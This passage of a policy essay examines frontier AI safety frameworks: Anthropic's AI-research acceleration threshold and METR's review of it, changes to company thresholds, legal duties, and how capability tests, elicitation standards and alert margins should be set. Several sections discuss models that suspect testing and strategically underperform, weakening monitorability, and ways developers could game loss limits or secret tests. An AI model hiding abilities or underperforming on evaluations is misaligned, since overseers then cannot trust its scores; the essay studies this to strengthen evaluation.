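If computing power still triples, the methods must become 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times. Since $27 = 3^3$, this is three years' progress on methods in one.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model to estimate how much more labour it takes to make research three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, puts the current figure at about ten times because new ideas get harder to find.

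In the February survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a median productivity gain of 100% from Opus 4.6. If the threshold referred to productivity, and those estimates were accurate, AI had already met it. Anthropic probably intended the harder reading, since the original wording described AI progress, but it did resolve the ambiguity in favour of the reading that was harder to meet.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

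Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the company's production code and had made research significantly faster but, in Anthropic's view, not twice as fast. Outside reviewers read a longer private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reported that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and that it described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

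In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR had about eleven weeks of access to internal data and also interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*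 (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

That range is too wide to tell whether progress has passed a threshold of exactly two. The measure METR was able to publish is an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, and the size of a speed-up on such a scale depends on the curve used to fit the scores. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check whether that evidence makes up for the weakness of the index.

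Cotra concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not by its current ones. In the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was not certain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

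The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This makes sense because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late. On November 2, Anthropic added to its filing that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But an expected doubling is harder for outsiders to examine than an observed one, because Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

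Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include:

- keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and misconduct by employees or models
- ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and tendencies
- reports on all this, with at least one independent reviewer.

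Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. For example, a developer should be able to show that even its most privileged employees couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, but it promises to delay development to meet them if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

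### Have the companies moved their own goalposts?

According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but then released an ASL-3 model without a public definition of ASL-4. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's 2025 version as better organized than the old one but not much of a commitment, because it didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

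In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI's two lowest levels no longer triggered anything, but thought they had helped people compare models. He called OpenAI's argument for dropping persuasion as a category "entirely unpersuasive". The framework now has no threshold for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own beliefs.

The companies reply that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them. Anthropic found the capability levels it had set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and says evaluation science can't yet give definitive answers. It also says it could have made its later safety levels easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

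This reply is convincing for several of the changes. An ability to copy itself may be harmless in a model that can do little else, and six months between tests is better than three if the shorter interval leads to careless work. The removal of the entry-level threshold looks harder to justify. Anthropic dropped it two weeks after admitting that it had become hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, and the current policy suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible. In Anthropic's defence, crossing the threshold would have required a report on the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own, and the company had already promised such reports for all its stronger models, whether or not they crossed it.

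Ambiguous tests also can't justify the change in what Anthropic must do when a model reaches a threshold. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could release a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic gave up that rule for its most demanding safeguards mainly because of competition, and because some of them may be impossible for one company to achieve. The decision may be strategically reasonable, but Anthropic would have faced the same choice even if its tests had been perfect.

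In November, days before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold it had written itself. That decision counts against a simple charge of moving goalposts. Companies have legal reasons to disclose such things in a prospectus, but Anthropic could have defended the opposite conclusion, since its newest model had not clearly met the threshold.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

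Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that change their framework must record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. Neither set of rules stops a company from loosening a threshold, as long as it documents the change.

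These duties may not apply to the companies' best-known safety policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to align with the Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework has its own section on how the company updates and approves it. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If regulators treat only the compliance documents as binding, a company could rewrite its main safety policy without justifying the change to regulators.

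## How should safety thresholds be tied to tests?

The most dangerous error in a safety test is a score that is too low, which can result from weak elicitation, a poor harness or a model that holds back. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes capabilities that can be "concealed but not counterfeited". This is true of abilities, but a model can get a high score from memorized answers. Success on new tasks does show that a model has the ability, but failure doesn't show that it lacks it.

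The developer's incentives make such errors more likely. A company benefits from advertising a high score, so it looks for the best harness and the best instructions. In a safety test, a low score saves the company money and avoids delay. Even without cheating, testers can make these errors by ending their search once they have a reassuring result.

### What a failed test can rule out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a rule-out test works only if success at the safe proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one:

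$$\text{dangerous} \Rightarrow \text{passes the proxy}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{fails the proxy} \Rightarrow \text{not dangerous}$$

Even when failing a test would rule out a dangerous ability, passing it proves little. A rule-out test also has to be easier than the dangerous task, so a test selected for being hard is unsuitable. A model could miss nine in ten questions on Humanity's Last Exam and still be able to guide a novice through an attack, because an attack doesn't require obscure expert knowledge in dozens of fields.

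Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would fail an easy test 2% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while a harmless model would fail them 50% and 95% of the time, respectively.

| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% |
| Fails the easy test | 1% |
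| Passes the easy test | 33% |
| Fails the hard test | 14% |
| Passes the hard test | 67% |

Failing the easy test is very reassuring and failing the hard one hardly changes anything. The hard test is useful for confirming danger.

Barnett and Thiergart think that when the worry is human misuse, evaluators can sometimes justify the claim that a proxy is necessary, if they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify it for an AI system acting by itself, which might find a route that no human would take and that doesn't require the tested skill.

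*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a proxy is to the task of concern, which is an improvement on asserting that they are similar. Before extending a result to less similar tasks, researchers would have to show that the proxy predicts performance on similar ones with an $R^2$ above 0.25. That is a low bar for ruling out a catastrophe, because an $R^2$ of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

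### Models that suspect a test

The 2% figure above holds only if the model tries to do well on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness", in a proposal quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

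If a high score leads to restrictions, a threshold can give a model that suspects it is being tested a reason to underperform, though it may still do its best. Bergemann and colleagues cite earlier research in which models strategically underperformed on evaluations. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of failing the easy test in the example, a model that fails has a 13% chance of being dangerous instead of 1%, which makes the easy test about as uninformative as the hard one.

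A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly makes low scores less reliable, because suspecting a test doesn't help a model do a new task it can't do. Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back, but this may not keep working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

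*Safety Cases* (2024) suggests a more direct check: training the model briefly on the proxy tasks. If the model is hiding an ability, a little training should bring it out. This assumes that training reliably reveals hidden abilities, which evaluators can test by teaching a model to hide a skill they know it has and seeing whether a second team can recover it.

### Define the threshold by the harm

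The companies' thresholds already describe harms in words rather than benchmark scores. That is the right starting point, but the companies don't settle in advance how test results relate to those descriptions, so this has to be argued again for each model.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests using risk thresholds, which set how much risk is acceptable, to help set capability thresholds, at which a company needs extra safety measures. For example, a government might decide that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack made possible by AI must stay below one in 10,000. Analysts would then estimate what ability would raise the risk above that level, such as being able to triple the number of people who could carry out the attack, and only then choose tests. When a test stops being informative, the definition of the ability stays the same, so anyone can see whether the company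 has replaced the test or changed the threshold.

No single test will cover such a definition. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with hacking, uses several groups of proxy tasks and matches the scores on each group to the abilities of different kinds of attacker. It warns that combined scores can miss how skills interact. A model that is fairly good at both finding software flaws and writing deceptive emails may be more dangerous than its average score suggests.

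The most direct indicator is a threat simulation. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes one in which novices work through a simulated sequence of the main steps in a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Evaluators measure how much the help raises the novices' success rate. A company can run quick tests on every model and reserve simulations for models that do well on those tests.

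A threshold based on several indicators also needs a rule for combining them. If an attack requires two skills, a model that lacks either one can't carry it out alone. If two separate routes lead to the same harm, evaluators have to rule out both. Because a model may fail a test of a skill it has, it is safer to require failures on at least two necessary steps in each route. Even two failures are weaker evidence than they look if the model recognized both times that it was being tested.

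Outside bodies should hold some of the tests in secret. The usual worry is that a developer that knows the questions will train the model to do well on them, but here it could train the model to do badly. For instance, it might remove only the virology facts in the test, leaving the model just as useful to an attacker who needs other facts. As with any secret test, the outside body has to run the model on machines the developer can't read.

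### Could a single number do the job?

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed pretraining loss, a measure that needs no test questions. It shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning (RL) teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

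In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

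Its main weakness is that it can't register what happens in the RL stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, gives these figures from Kaplan's article, where the capability index combines results from many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

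A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let o3 through, though o3 is the more capable model. It would also encourage companies to rely more on RL, which has its own alignment problems.

Loss per token is also difficult to compare across companies. Models read text in tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. A rule that stops models with a loss per token below 0.7 would stop only the second.

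A developer could also game a loss limit by making its model look weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would have poor loss on ordinary text but be no less dangerous. They still think a loss limit would be good, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

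According to oaoage, Anthropic instead intends to track indicators of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures suit the AI-research threshold, which applies to a whole company rather than one model. For weapons, a drop in loss is most useful as a quick signal to run the slower tests. Because RL can add so much capability, the absence of a drop should never count as evidence of safety.

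### How hard testers should try

A rule-out test needs a standard of elicitation, since a low score means little without one. Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless less advanced ones can conclusively rule out the risk. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* is more specific and argues that training the model on similar tasks is a key part of adequate safety testing.

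Training a model on imitations of a test makes an advertised score unreliable, because the gain may not carry over to other work. But evaluators want that gain when they are testing whether a dangerous capability can be ruled out. If a model still fails after practising on a thousand similar tasks, an attacker who has done less to prepare it is unlikely to succeed.

The harness matters just as much. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different one. So the standard should require testers to use the best harness available and a version of the model without safety refusals, train the model on similar tasks, and give it repeated attempts. It should also include a check on the testers. A company could pay a second team to try to beat the first team's score, and treat the first result as invalid if the second team raises the score by more than an agreed amount.

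METR's *Autonomy evals guide* aims for a level of effort that a small, experienced team could manage within a month. Whether that is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, testers have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for a model acting by itself, testers have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to show that they have.

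### Where to set the alarm

Evaluators test models only from time to time, so a warning has to come before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's framework has alert thresholds for this, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's rules on testing frequency a score of only 10%, partly because they mention a "safety buffer" without specifying its size.

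The size is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose capability doubles every four months, evaluators test every three months, and the company needs one month to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test. Evaluators catch it three months later, and the safeguards take effect a month after that. Capability has doubled in the meantime, so the trigger must sit at half the dangerous level. In general, with $t$ months between tests, $r$ months to respond and a doubling time of $d$ months,

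$$\frac{\text{trigger}}{\text{dangerous level}} = 2^{-(t+r)/d}$$

| Doubling time | Between tests | Response | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 50% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 71% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | 30% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 2 months | 3 months | 1 month | 25% |

Setting a safety threshold at "half the dangerous level" makes sense only on a scale where halving is meaningful, such as METR's time horizon. If a 40-hour horizon would be dangerous, the threshold would be 20 hours. This doesn't work for a test scored in percentages, because a model with half the ability won't necessarily get half the score.

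Measurement error can be larger than the whole margin between the trigger and the dangerous level. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound of 60 hours. The estimate is well below a 20-hour trigger, but the upper bound is above the dangerous level of 40 hours. A decision to rule out danger should use the upper bound, so Opus 4.6 would have reached the trigger.

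The margin also becomes too small when progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in 2024. If growth sped up that much in the example, the four-month doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months and the trigger would have to drop from 50% to 38%. Companies should therefore recalculate the trigger at every test.

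Even then the formula gives only a minimum, because it assumes smooth growth. Barnett and Thiergart warn that abilities may jump, and that nobody can predict how long before the danger warning signs will appear. For the same reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends testing on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for someone to notice a jump.

### Name the next test before the old one wears out

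When a company's rule-out test is saturated, the company has to choose a replacement just when a harder test would be most convenient for it. It can prevent this by naming the next test in its framework in advance, along with the score at which that test takes over. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting criteria for retiring or revising a benchmark as part of managing it over its lifetime.

A developer that changes tests can run both for a while to find the score on the new test that matches the old threshold. The developer discussed earlier promised safeguards at 80% on a test of laboratory know-how, then switched to a harder test when its model scored 84%. If it had first given both tests to a dozen models, it might have found that those scoring about 80% on the old test scored about 30% on the new one. The new trigger would then be 30%, and the developer's model, which scored 35% on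 the new test, would still need the safeguards. If the developer thinks the old trigger was too cautious, it can say so and give evidence about harm.

Methods for linking tests are already in use. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that placing models and benchmarks on a shared scale shows which tests have become too easy for a given model. Anthropic used such an index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy.

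But tests can't be replaced with harder ones indefinitely. Each new test has to be harder than the last but still easier than the dangerous task, and that range narrows as models get closer to being dangerous. The METR staff member thought it likely that by the middle of 2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. The post adds that once AI systems are dangerous, even an accurate measurement won't be reassuring.

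### When no working test remains

A framework therefore needs a default for when no working test remains, and the safest is to treat the threshold as reached. A test works only if it meets the elicitation standard, some existing model can pass it, and the upper bound on the new model's ability lies below the trigger. The second condition guards against a test that every model fails because the test is broken.

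*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that once a model reaches a capability threshold, a developer can no longer justify releasing it by arguing that it is incapable of harm, and must add safeguards. The default extends this to cases where the developer can't establish whether the model is capable of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar approach when they couldn't rule out dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4 and Astra, but a written rule would not leave the decision to the company each time. It would also keep companies from gaining an advantage by letting their tests lapse.

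Barnett and Thiergart go further, proposing that regulators halt development if a company can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. That seems right when no adequate safeguards exist. If they do, requiring them is much less disruptive than halting development, and companies are more likely to accept that as the default.

### Who checks the changes

A small revision can weaken any part of this arrangement, so people outside the company should review each change to a threshold, trigger, test or elicitation standard before it takes effect. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, with a justification for each, and have independent experts assess them.

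Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the models.

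Publication conflicts with commercial secrecy, and Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The terms of METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggest a minimum standard. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusion, but they know how much it relies on evidence they can't see.

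Reviewers' independence is another weak point. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules, whose check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will end its access to the company. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. This reduces its power over any one of them, but it can still withdraw the invitation. A law could remove that power. Dario Amodei has proposed principles for legislation that include embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

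### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

The METR staff member calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over $1 million, not counting task design. Developers of leading models can afford that, but time is a harder constraint. Trials with people take months, and models may saturate a new test before its designers finish it. This is a reason to start on the next test early and to have one outside body build it for all the companies.

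Keeping tests secret also prevents public scrutiny, which is partly why FrontierMath's errors lasted so long. Once a successor test has taken over, the outside body can publish the old one with its answers and past results, leaving out any questions that would themselves help an attacker. The public could then check each decision, though only after a delay. Until then, a second outside group should have access to the questions.

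False alarms are unavoidable with easy tests. In the example above, two-thirds of the models that pass the easy test are harmless. Unnecessary safeguards get in the way of legitimate scientists, and people may learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost $c$ and on the harm $h$ it would prevent if the model is dangerous. It pays when the probability of danger $p$ satisfies

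$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

If safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent $100 billion of harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1%. A halt that cost $50 billion and prevented the same harm would be worth it only if that chance exceeded 50%. A model that passes the easy test has a 33% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to justify the safeguards but not the halt. A sensible company would therefore add the safeguards at once, run a threat simulation, and remove them if the simulation shows the model gives little help.

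### Judgement and fixed rules

Some critics would rely less on tests. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that benchmarks miss how models "perform for the test", and that governing through inquiry would work better. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has warned that safety commitments tied to capability levels depend on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations are not on track to fill that role. Both have a point. An investigator who spends weeks with a model can notice a route to harm that no test designer thought of, and the uneven results of real models rarely fit a rule written a year earlier.

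People with a stake in the answer have a poor record of judging it, though, as Anthropic's survey of 16 employees showed. Fixed rules and judgement can work together if safeguards are easier to add than to remove. Staff and outside reviewers should be free to add safeguards based on their judgement, whatever the test scores are. To remove safeguards, a company should need a working test and the outside reviewers' agreement. Mistakes of judgement would then mostly lead to unnecessary safeguards, which a company can remove later.
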